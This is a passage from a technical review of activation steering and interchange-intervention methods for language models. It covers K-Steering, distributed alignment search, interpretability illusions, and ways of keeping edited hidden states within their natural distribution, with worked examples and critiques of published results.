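However, the measure may favour K-Steering. The final-layer classifier has the same design as the one that guides the edits. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so part of the edit can remain at the final layer, where the classifier might detect it even if the text hardly changes.

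A check on the text itself gave weaker results for K-Steering. For each model, dataset and number of targets, Oozeer and colleagues took the combination of targets where the classifier's scores for K-Steering and CAA differed most, and asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the texts. K-Steering had scored higher with the classifier in all 15 cases, but it scored higher with GPT-4o-mini in only 10. If each case were a coin toss, K-Steering would win 10 or more about 15% of the time. With three targets, where a gradient should help most, CAA won three of the five cases.

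They also tried steering Llama towards one debating style and away from another, scoring the text from 0 to 1. When they edited all layers in a single step, K-Steering averaged 0.75 over six pairs of styles and CAA averaged 0.78. K-Steering with up to ten steps at one layer averaged 0.73. More steps helped when each step was small, but with large steps the text became incoherent. These tests used different layers and strengths, so they don't isolate the effect of repeating the update. Still, they don't show the advantage that the two-number example suggests.

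To remove an attribute, Oozeer and colleagues use a different edit, which reverses the state's component along the gradient $v$ of that attribute's score:

$$h' = h - 2\,\frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v.$$

This edit beat a CAA-style removal on six of ten debating styles but on none of the six tones. It lowers the score only if the hidden state $h$ had a positive component along the direction $v$. With $v = (1, 0)$ and $h = (-1, 0.5)$, the edit gives $(1, 0.5)$, which pushes the state towards the unwanted attribute.

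K-Steering didn't change average accuracy on 171 general-knowledge questions, while CAA lowered it by up to 4.5 percentage points. *ORBIT* (2026) notes the practical drawback that the classifier covers a fixed set of attributes.

### Other gradient methods in 2026

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, follow the gradient of a nonlinear score without training a classifier. They collect hidden states $b_j$ that show the wanted behaviour and $a_i$ that show its opposite, and score a new state by how similar it is to each group:

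$$S(h) = \operatorname*{mean}_j\, k(h, b_j) - \operatorname*{mean}_i\, k(h, a_i).$$

If the similarity $k$ is the ordinary dot product, the gradient at every state is CAA's fixed vector. If $k$ falls with distance, nearby examples mostly determine the direction, so the edit depends on the state.

They tested six behaviours, such as flattering the user, with 50 multiple-choice questions each. A system prompt discouraged each behaviour, and they measured the probability the model gave to the answer that showed it. The table gives the average probabilities in per cent, along with scores on general tests.

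| Model and measure | No steering | Fixed vector | Kernel gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, behaviour | 21.8 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, general tests | 71.7 | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| Mistral-7B, behaviour | 31.7 | 66.3 | 81.3 |
| Mistral-7B, general tests | 69.7 | 58.8 | 62.3 |

The kernel gradient steered Mistral more strongly than the fixed vector did, and with less damage. On Gemma, its steering advantage was small and came mostly from one behaviour, and it did more damage than the fixed vector.

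*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including ODESteer, on two Gemma-2 models. ODESteer follows the gradient of a learned nonlinear function in several steps. No method that edits hidden states made the target concept appear more strongly in the output than simple prompting did without also causing more side effects, such as less fluent text.

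They list the thirteen methods that raised a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by at least 0.1 out of 2 on the smaller model. The list includes neither ODESteer nor steering with a linear probe's weights. But they used layer 20 for all single-layer edits, and these two methods might work better at other layers.

### A null result in a looped model

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried to steer whether a model's answers are correct. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Probes could predict from its hidden states whether an answer would be right, so Kirin tried seven ways of turning such information into a steering direction. Three used adapters, small trained modules that produce the edit.

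| Direction | Size of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's weights | 6 tasks per setting | No intended change in success |
| Average difference between successful and unsuccessful answers | 6 tasks per setting | No intended change |
| Probe's weights, rescaled | 6 tasks | No intended change |
| Gradient of a probe's score | 18 scored results | No better than a random direction |
| Adapter based on a classifier | 42 scored results | No reliable effect |
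| Adapter trained to favour the correct answer | 8 tasks | No effect when the model wrote freely |
| Adapter trained by reinforcement learning | 12 tasks, 4 answers each | Success rate 0.479 (random direction 0.458, no steering 0.438) |

If each answer in the last row counts as right or wrong, these scores correspond to 23, 22 and 21 correct answers out of 48. A test this small could easily miss a useful effect, and Kirin limits the conclusion to the methods, strengths and sample sizes tried.

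The edits were also weak. Kirin applied them only at the last token of the prompt, and their effects lasted about 32 tokens. Even at the highest strength, a direction of length 1 changed each number in the hidden state by only about 0.0003 on average. K-Steering, by contrast, edits every position and uses the largest strength that keeps the text coherent. Kirin suggests that the strengths may have been too small, or that the model's training had not connected these directions to success.

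Correctness may also be harder to steer than tone. In Kirin's later tests, the model's confidence and simple facts about a question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. A correctness probe may therefore partly detect how hard a question is, and making a hidden state resemble one from an easier question doesn't make the question easier.

### Why a good probe can steer badly

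A linear probe's gradient points along its weights, which can differ greatly from the direction in which a property changes the hidden state. Suppose the hidden states of true and false statements differ on average by 1 in their first number and by 0.2 in their second. Within each group, the first number has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.01. The best linear probe divides each average difference by the corresponding variance, which gives weights of (1, 20). A step along the gradient therefore moves the second number 20 times as far as the first, although true and false statements differ mostly in the first.

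Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They gradually varied the steering direction from one similar to these probe weights to the plain average difference. To compare the directions fairly, they chose steering strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

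The best directions for detecting truthfulness shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the average difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the average difference, though other directions did better. The experiments used directions calculated from a formula and did not include nonlinear probes, whose gradients might behave differently.

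*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one direction perfectly separated made-up names from real ones but barely changed how the model responded to them. Rotating it 15 degrees towards a direction that causes refusal raised one kind of refusal from 13% to 60% on a held-out test.

A probe's score can also depend on largely different parts of a network than the output does. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that disabling components that mattered only for the next token changed that token in at least 92% of cases but barely changed the probe's score.

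In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), changing only the hidden states used to derive the steering vector also substantially changed how well it worked. The best vectors came from states just before the model produced or continued the behaviour.

### Control and explanation

Successful steering may reveal little about how a model works. K-Steering optimizes the edit for an expert tone, and a judge then checks the output for that tone. The edit could succeed by making technical words more likely, even if the model normally produces an expert tone in another way.

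In the Othello experiments, by contrast, the loss specified only the colour of a disc, and the test was whether the model then predicted the right legal moves. Such a result is also harder to get by accident, because many edits could make a text sound more casual, but few would change the answer to a sum from 12 to exactly 51.

Choosing the layer and strength with the largest effect makes sense when the goal is to control the model, but it can favour edits that take the hidden state off-distribution. Some methods try to return steered states to the natural distribution. Even then, researchers need to test whether the output changed because the model uses the property or because the edit pushed the output directly.

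Steering can provide such a test if researchers predict a consequence that isn't part of the loss. For example, they could edit a model's hidden states until a probe places Kyoto in France, then ask the model which currency people use in Kyoto. If it answers "euro", its later layers have probably combined the edited country with stored information about currencies, something that making a text sound even more French would not show.

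Like other failed edits, failed steering doesn't show that a model ignores a property. The outcome may also depend on things the edit leaves unchanged, or the measure of success may be too crude. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) addresses the second problem in a study of empathy. Edits along directions that detect empathy changed automated empathy scores at most partially, and the study treats an unchanged score as informative only if a positive control shows that the scores can measure that kind of empathy in the model's texts.

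Kirin checked that the edits reached the model's output, but none of the seven methods raised success. We therefore can't tell whether the model doesn't use the property or whether no edit of this size could have raised success.

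## Swapping in hidden states from other inputs

A gradient edit constructs a new value for a property, and in the arithmetic models the later layers could not use the results. Researchers can instead take the value from a hidden state the model produced on another input. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they run the model on a base input and a source input, copy part of the source's hidden state into the base's, and let the model finish its computation on the base input.

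Suppose the base is "The boy with the keys ___ the door" and the source is the same sentence with "boys". If copying part of the source's hidden state into the base changes the model's prediction from "locks" to "lock", that part contains information the later layers use to choose the verb. Copying the whole state wouldn't show which information they use, because it brings over everything that differs between the two inputs. To test one property, researchers need to find the part of the state that holds it.

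### Learning which part to copy

The simplest approach is to copy some of the individual numbers in the hidden state. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show how this can fail. The network receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and decides whether both are true. Its hidden state is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

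$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20° - x_2\sin 20°, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20° + x_2\cos 20°.$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. The hypothesis is that it stores the two inputs separately and then combines them. If so, copying the first input's value from (true, true) into (false, true) should change the answer from false to true.

| Hidden state | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
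| Base (false, true) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source (true, true) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base with $h_1$ copied | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base rotated back, first number copied, rotated again | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

Copying $h_1$ fails because both hidden numbers mix the two inputs. Rotating the state back by 20 degrees separates the inputs, and the swap then works.

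Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. Four possible bases and four possible sources give 16 swaps. Copying $h_1$ gives the wrong answer only in the case shown, so its accuracy is 94%, even though it copies the wrong thing. A network that always answered "false" would score 75%. High accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a poor hypothesis would score.

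Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation by gradient descent. With $R$ for the rotation, the edited state is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big((I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for each one to keep. For a single direction $v$ of length 1, this becomes

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

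For each pair of inputs, the hypothesis predicts an answer after the swap. Training adjusts $R$ to make the model give that answer, while the model's weights stay fixed.

Researchers must also choose how many coordinates to copy. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over this number. A variant called Boundless DAS learns it together with the rotation. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a study of this kind on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

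### Training on the predicted answer

A probe edit requires hidden states labelled with a property, and its optimisation doesn't use the model's output. DAS requires suitable pairs of inputs and a hypothesis precise enough to predict the answer after every swap. Researchers then train it on the same kind of answers they later use to measure its success.

Because DAS is trained using the right answers, a success may partly reflect the training. The swap should therefore also work on new pairs, and the same search should fail for rival hypotheses. DAS passed this test of rival hypotheses in the arithmetic models, where it succeeded for the squares and failed for the sum and difference. A DAS failure is more informative than a failed probe edit, because the search found no set of directions that produced the right answers even when trained on them.

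Geiger and colleagues also compared rival hypotheses. They trained a network to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. In the first layer, DAS found separate sets of directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", with up to 100% accuracy. The best alignment with groups of individual neurons reached only 73%. DAS scored about 50%, which is chance, on the rival hypothesis that the layer stores the identity of the first object. This failure is more convincing than the success because these scores come from the examples DAS was trained on, and it couldn't fit the rival hypothesis even there.

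A swap can also succeed because it copies something the model later uses to compute the property, as with $a$ and $a^2$ in the arithmetic model. To test for this, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside the part that the first had found. In the matching task, they could not find the first object's identity in that part, so the network seems to store whether the objects match.

DAS gave the opposite result on a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a part of layer 9 that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other, with 100% accuracy. But DAS could also swap the identity of a single word within this part, with 97 to 98% accuracy, so BERT was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them.

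Researchers also need to know whether a swap changes only its target. RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang, Wu and colleagues published in 2024, tests this using facts about entities such as cities. Swapping a city's country should change the model's answer about the country but not, for example, about the continent. RAVEL measures selectivity from the model's answers, so it doesn't depend on validation probes.

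### Real parts in an unreal combination

A swap can create a hidden state that the model never produces, even though every value in it comes from a real hidden state. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Suppose the real states are all the points within distance 1 of (0, 0). Taking the first number from the real state (1, 0) and the second from the real state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is not a real state because its distance from (0, 0) is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

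If the real states are spread evenly over the disc, about one swap in ten between random states ends up outside it. Grant and colleagues also show that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes keeps every swap inside, because any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others. DAS can rotate the axes, but this helps only if the states form a box in the rotated coordinates.

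Grant and colleagues then compared edited and natural hidden states in language models for three methods: mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two groups of states; Boundless DAS; and a sparse autoencoder, which replaces each state with an approximation built from its learned features. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points in one set have to move to match another set. For all three methods, the edited states were farther from the natural states than a comparison set of natural states was. They give the sizes of these differences only in a graph, and they stress that such a difference doesn't make a method's conclusions wrong.

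### When a departure matters

A departure from the natural distribution is harmless if it makes no difference to the computation in question. If $\psi$ stands for the later layers, an added vector $v$ is harmless to their overall result when

$$\psi(h + v) = \psi(h)$$

for every relevant state $h$. In one of Grant and colleagues' cases, the later layers use only the sign of a number $b$. Say that $b$ is 1 when another number $a$ is low and 3 when $a$ is high. Copying the 1 into a state with a high $a$ creates a combination that never occurs naturally. Since $b$ is still positive, the output stays the same.

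A pernicious departure activates a pathway that real inputs leave inactive, as happened in the hand-built network from the same study. Grant and colleagues extended this network to show that an edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, which they call dormant behavioural changes. They added a class C and a number $c$ supplied by the context. For the edited state that reached class A through a normally inactive unit, the scores are

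$$A = 0.25, \qquad B = 0.25, \qquad C = c - 0.5,$$

and ties go to the class that comes first. The network therefore answers A as long as $c$ is no more than 0.75, and C above that. With the real states, it answers C only once $c$ exceeds 1.25. An experiment in which $c$ never exceeds 0.75 would show a clean switch to class A and miss the other effect. Testing a language model in every possible context isn't feasible.

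Such pathways matter less when researchers only want to control a model's output than when they want to explain how it normally works.

An edited state's distance from real ones doesn't reliably separate the two kinds of departure. Liu and Chen tested distance measures on models with planted pathways, where they knew which successful edits depended on a pathway. They scored each measure by how often it rated such an edit as more suspicious than a genuine success, so guessing would score 0.5. On the task about "he" and "she", distance to nearby real states scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the edits that depended on a planted pathway were usually closer to real states than the genuine successes were.

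A test on later layers worked better. It forced each unit there back into the range it has on real inputs that lead to the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed single units out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every unit stayed in range and just the combination of their values was unusual.

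### Training swaps to stay close to real states

The counterfactual latent loss trains DAS to produce realistic states as well as the right answers. Researchers collect natural states that already have the values the swap is supposed to produce, and average them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. With $h'$ for the edited state, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|h' - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h', h_{\text{CL}}),$$

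where the last term is the cosine similarity between the two states. They add $L_{\text{CL}}$, multiplied by a weight, to the usual DAS loss.

Grant and colleagues tested this with Boundless DAS on the 7-billion-parameter model. At small weights, the edited states moved closer to the natural distribution without any loss of interchange intervention accuracy. But the method requires suitable targets. The original data rarely contained an input with the right combination of values, so they generated one for each swap. Generating inputs is possible when a program can write them, but may be difficult for ordinary text.

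They also tried a version of the loss that compares only the part of the state DAS has identified as relevant. In a small artificial task, training on this loss alone reduced the distance from natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. In a second artificial task, they learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another group, where the new loss gave better results than ordinary DAS training. Across 30 training runs, greater distance from the natural states predicted lower accuracy on the second group.

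Reducing the distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. Liu and Chen tried a more direct remedy on GPT-2 by penalising unusual activity in the later layers. In the versions where the planted pathways were visible in single units, the penalty cut the share of successful edits on the "he" and "she" task that depended mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5% to below 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, it still found some successful edits, and at least 92% of those used the planted pathways despite the penalty.

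### A swap test of verbal confidence

Some experiments swap whole states without learning any directions. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B computes its reply when asked how confident it is in an answer. The model might compute its confidence only when it has to reply, or it might already have done so by the end of its answer. They focused on the line break right after the answer, before the model states its confidence.

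They replaced the hidden state at this line break with one from another question. Putting a state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. The effect was strongest at layer 26. The same swap one token later had no such effect.

The swap also brings over information about the other question and answer, which could disrupt the model. As a baseline, Kumaran and colleagues therefore also swapped hidden states between answers with the same level of confidence, matching questions and answers for length. Swaps between different levels had larger effects than this baseline, in the direction of the source's confidence. This comparison separates the effect of confidence from general disruption, which many of the gradient-edit experiments could not do.

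They also checked whether other edits in the study had pushed the hidden states outside their natural range. They measured how much each edit changed a state and compared that change with ordinary differences between trials. The table shows results at layer 25, at the line break. The natural range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Edit | Cosine similarity | Natural range | Length ratio | Natural range |
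|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker steering | 0.999 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.96–1.04 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Stronger steering | 0.992–0.994 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.91–1.10 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Replacement with an average state | 0.999 | 0.998–1.000 | 0.995 | 0.90–1.10 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that all their edits stayed within the natural variation, but the table supports this only for the weaker steering and the average state. The stronger steering had a cosine similarity of 0.992, below the natural minimum of 0.998. The gap looks small only because natural states are so alike. These similarities correspond to angles of about 7.3 and 3.6 degrees, so the stronger steering turned the state about twice as far as the edge of the natural range. The table does not include the swaps.

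The researchers point out that edits made one token later moved the states about as far without affecting confidence. This is some evidence against general damage, though the later layers may rely less on that token. A check like this takes little compute and is useful for detecting large departures, but it compares only the overall direction and length of the edited state, so it could easily miss the kind of pathway that Liu and Chen planted.

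### Do learned swaps create the mechanism they find?

Makelov and colleagues argue that a learned direction may mix a part that the model ignores with a part that is normally dormant. Copying hidden-state values from another input along that direction then activates the dormant part.

Makelov and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 with sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just before naming the person John hands something to. The model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work suggested that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this. They copied this information between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. A successful swap should make the model prefer "John".

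| What they copied | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole internal state of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two names, and a reduction above 100% means the model scores the wrong name higher on average. Copying everything in the MLP slightly strengthened the original preference, but copying one direction removed almost half of it. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers left out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. They conclude that the swap created a signal the MLP does not normally produce.

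Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and got similar numbers, but they interpret them differently. They say that the switching of only about 4% of answers shows that DAS failed to find the information in the MLP, and that this is the correct result. They found a direction with 70% accuracy in the hidden state after layer 8. For comparison, they cite accuracies of around 85% in the work on Alpaca.

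They also object to measuring success by the change in preference. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often contribute to one decision, so a component that reliably removes half of the preference is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

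Wu and colleagues also object to the test that leaves out the ineffective part of a direction. They apply it to a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and computes its output as $2h_2 + h_3$. Both sides treat $h_3$ as genuinely carrying the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying $h_3$ from the source changes the output from 1 to 5. Removing the ineffective part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which by their calculation changes the output to only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject a genuine direction.

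This calculation depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues expect the drop to be even larger when that direction is rescaled to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, but copying along the rescaled direction gives an output of exactly 5. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because the network has only one output, so this toy network can't show whether the test works.

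The reply's wider point is still sound. Real hidden states vary in directions that the next layer ignores, and a genuine direction may well include some of that variation, so an ineffective part doesn't prove an illusion by itself. The comparison with the whole MLP is stronger evidence, because it used only activations that had occurred together and it showed no effect in the predicted direction. It resembles the comparison Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend, and researchers can make it after any learned swap.

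Makelov and colleagues expect such illusions to be common in MLP layers. Liu and Chen found that DAS readily uses hidden pathways when they exist, but they found little sign of them in most unmodified models. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times after they excluded the main genuine direction and the most variable component of the hidden state, and none of these successes relied on units outside their usual range. However, this check detected at most 2.6% of the cases in which a planted pathway kept every unit in range, so pathways of that kind could be common and go undetected.

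### Can a flexible map fit any hypothesis?

DAS uses a rotation, so it can find a property only if the model stores it along straight directions. The general definition of such swaps allows any invertible map between hidden states and coordinates. A nonlinear map could find properties stored in more complicated ways, but it could also compute the property itself instead of finding it in the model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear map can align any network with any algorithm.

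The reason is that after the swap, the map has to turn the new combination of coordinates back into a hidden state, and many of these combinations never arise from a real input. Training can teach the map to send each of them to any hidden state that gives the predicted answer. In the sentence about the boy, every combination marked "plural" could go to a state that already makes the model write "lock". The swap would then work perfectly even if the model didn't represent grammatical number at this layer, as long as the map could compute number from the words.

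Restricting the map to a rotation makes this much harder, but does not completely prevent it. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to networks with random weights, which solved the matching task no better than chance. In small networks, the swaps could not produce the predicted answers either. When the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, accuracy rose above chance, because DAS had many more random directions to search. Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. Even so, a modest accuracy in a very wide network may reflect the search and not the model.

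A random network is therefore a useful control for any map, linear or not. If the map fits an untrained network as well as a trained one, its accuracy is not evidence of what the model learned in training. Testing the map on new inputs can reveal whether it has only memorised its training pairs. This test is less helpful if the map has learned the algorithm, just as a powerful probe may learn to parse sentences by itself.

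Nonlinear probes used for gradient edits are less prone to this problem. Such a probe may also do some computation of its own, but it isn't trained to make the model give the predicted answer. In the arithmetic models, edits made with nonlinear probes failed and gave no false support to the hypothesis.

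## Keeping edits within the learned distribution of hidden states

Grant and colleagues found that common interventions can push hidden states outside their natural distribution. To avoid this, researchers need a description of where real states lie. The simplest description is the average and spread of a group of states. A fitted curve captures more of their shape. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, can learn the distribution without assuming a shape in advance.

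### Matching the average and spread

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest edit that makes one group of hidden states resemble another. They considered affine edits, which multiply a state by a matrix and add a vector, and measured an edit's size by the average squared distance it moves the states.

If the groups only need the same average, the smallest edit adds the difference between the averages to every state. This gives a justification for steering with a fixed vector. If the groups must also have the same covariance (how much each number varies, and how the numbers vary together), the smallest edit from a source group $s$ to a target group $t$ is

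$$h' = \mu_t + W(h - \mu_s), \qquad W = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2},$$

where $\mu$ is a group's average and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix.

When the hidden state is a single number, $W$ is the target group's standard deviation divided by the source group's. Suppose the source group has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target group has mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The edit is then $h' = 4 + 2h$, which moves a state at 1 to 6, keeping it one standard deviation above its group's mean. Adding only the difference in means moves it to 5, which is still an ordinary value for the target group. The mean shift does more harm when moving states from the target group to the source group. It moves a state at 8 to 4, four standard deviations above the source mean, while matching the spread as well moves it to 2.

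Some researchers match the mean and standard deviation of each number in the hidden state separately, as one baseline in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) does. This ignores how the numbers vary together. If two numbers are independent in the source group but nearly equal in the target group, they will still be independent after the edit.

Singh and colleagues tested their edits on a classifier that predicts people's professions from hidden states of their biographies. They moved the states of men's biographies towards those of women's, then measured the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly.

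| Model | No edit | Mean shift | Mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

Matching the covariance reduced the gap most, and accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. When they used the edits to make GPT-2's text less toxic, the share of toxic completions fell from 25% to 16% with the mean shift alone, and to 9% when they also matched the covariance. But perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7 respectively, so a more realistic spread of hidden states did not make the text more natural. They suggest that this was partly because they fitted the edits on the last tokens of sentences but applied them at every token.

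Matching the spread of hidden states doesn't always improve steering. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.14 and 0.27 for an affine method on two Gemma-2 models, compared with 0.18 and 0.32 for the mean shift. The benchmark scores concept, relevance and fluency together, from 0 to 2.

A mean and a covariance also capture little of a group's shape. If half of the target states were at 2 and half at 6, their mean would still be 4 and their standard deviation 2. The edit would then move a source state at 0 to 4, where there are no real states.

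### Following a curve through real states

Hidden states for an ordered property, such as the size of a number, can lie along a curve. An edit along a straight line between two realistic states can then leave the natural distribution.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave the small language model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution, so the mean and spread it had inferred could be read from its output. The researchers collected final-layer states for lists with means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100. These states lay along a curve.

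They then edited states from lists with a mean of 300 so that the model would predict numbers around 500. One edit went halfway along the straight line from the average state for 300 to the average state for 700. The other followed a spline, a smooth curve fitted through the average states. The straight-line edit was less selective because it changed the spread of the predicted numbers as well as their mean. It made them spread much too widely, while the spline kept the spread closer to 100.

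A linear probe distinguished the nine means with 99% accuracy in the last layer, but moving a state along the difference between the probe's weight vectors for 700 and 300 also distorted the predictions. Following a smooth path through the weight vectors worked better, though only between about 300 and 500. Sarfati and colleagues didn't test ordinary gradient edits, but nothing keeps those edits on the curve either.

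Only the output layer comes after the edited states, so the experiment can't show how the model computes with an inferred mean. In a follow-up, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) edited the states at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. For questions like "What day is four days after Monday?", the average states for the seven answers form a loop. When an edit followed the loop from one day to another, the probability moved smoothly through the days in between. When an edit followed a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle of the line an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any day.

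They also compared distances between average hidden states with distances between the model's outputs. The table shows the correlations.

| Task | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

In a reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues optimised hidden states to make the outputs change in a natural order, and the resulting path curved in the same way as the real states. Because the optimisation targeted only the outputs, this is good evidence that the curve matters to the model's behaviour.

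But a curve adds little to many counterfactual tests. An edit from Tuesday to Friday ends at the same average state whichever path it takes, and singular and plural have no values between them. Replacing the hidden state with a point on the path can also discard other information about the particular question. Fitting the spline requires labelled states, although *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a way to learn the surface without labels.

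### Stopping before the state goes too far

In-Distribution Steering keeps the straight line but limits how far the state moves along it. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *In-Distribution Steering*, add CAA's average-difference vector $v$ and choose the largest strength $\alpha$ for which

$$d(h + \alpha v) \le d_{95}.$$

Here $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the target group's average, which measures distance relative to how much the group varies in each direction. The limit $d_{95}$ is the distance within which 95% of the group's real states lie. If no point on the line falls within $d_{95}$, the method uses the strength that minimizes $d$.

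In the one-number example, if the target group is normally distributed, the limit is 1.96 standard deviations, so the highest allowed value is 7.92. The method moves a state at 1 to 7.92, with a strength of 1.73. This suits steering, where a larger effect is better, but 6 would be a more natural counterfactual for that state.

Vogels and colleagues compared this with a fixed strength of 1 and with MERA, a method that moves the state until its value along the steering direction reaches a threshold. MERA's rule resembles editing until a linear probe changes its prediction. The table shows results averaged over three free-text tests. The first number is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, and a negative number means steering spoiled answers that were already right.

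| Method | Gemma-2-2B, corrected | Gemma-2-2B, perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B, corrected | Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.49 | 5.96 | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Fixed strength | 0.41 | 5.54 | 0.33 | 4.13 |
| Threshold (MERA) | 0.15 | 9.38 | −0.06 | 11.93 |

Stopping the edit at the edge of the real states worked much better than stopping at a threshold on the steering direction. Using the threshold sometimes reduced the text to repeated fragments. However, the distance check covers only the main directions of variation, which account for 40% of the variance, so an edited state could be unusual in the others. The check also assumes that real states fill an ellipsoid. If they form a loop, as the weekday states do, the centre has the lowest distance even though no real states are there.

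### A diffusion model of hidden states

If hidden states form a loop, a diffusion model can in principle learn that the loop's centre is empty. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models called Generative Latent Priors on hidden states from two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

They ran each language model on web pages and collected a billion hidden states from a middle layer, without labels. After rescaling each number to mean 0 and variance 1, they mixed every state $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

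$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon.$$

The amount of noise, $t$, varies at random between 0 and 1. The diffusion model receives $z_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction from the real state to the noise. Taking small steps in the opposite direction then turns pure noise into a new hidden state.

To repair an edited state, they start from the edited state instead of pure noise:

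1. Add a steering vector to the hidden state and rescale the result.
2. Mix it with an equal share of noise, so that $t = 0.5$.
3. Remove the noise in 20 small steps.
4. Undo the rescaling and let the language model continue from there.

More noise lets the diffusion model correct larger errors but hides more of the original state.

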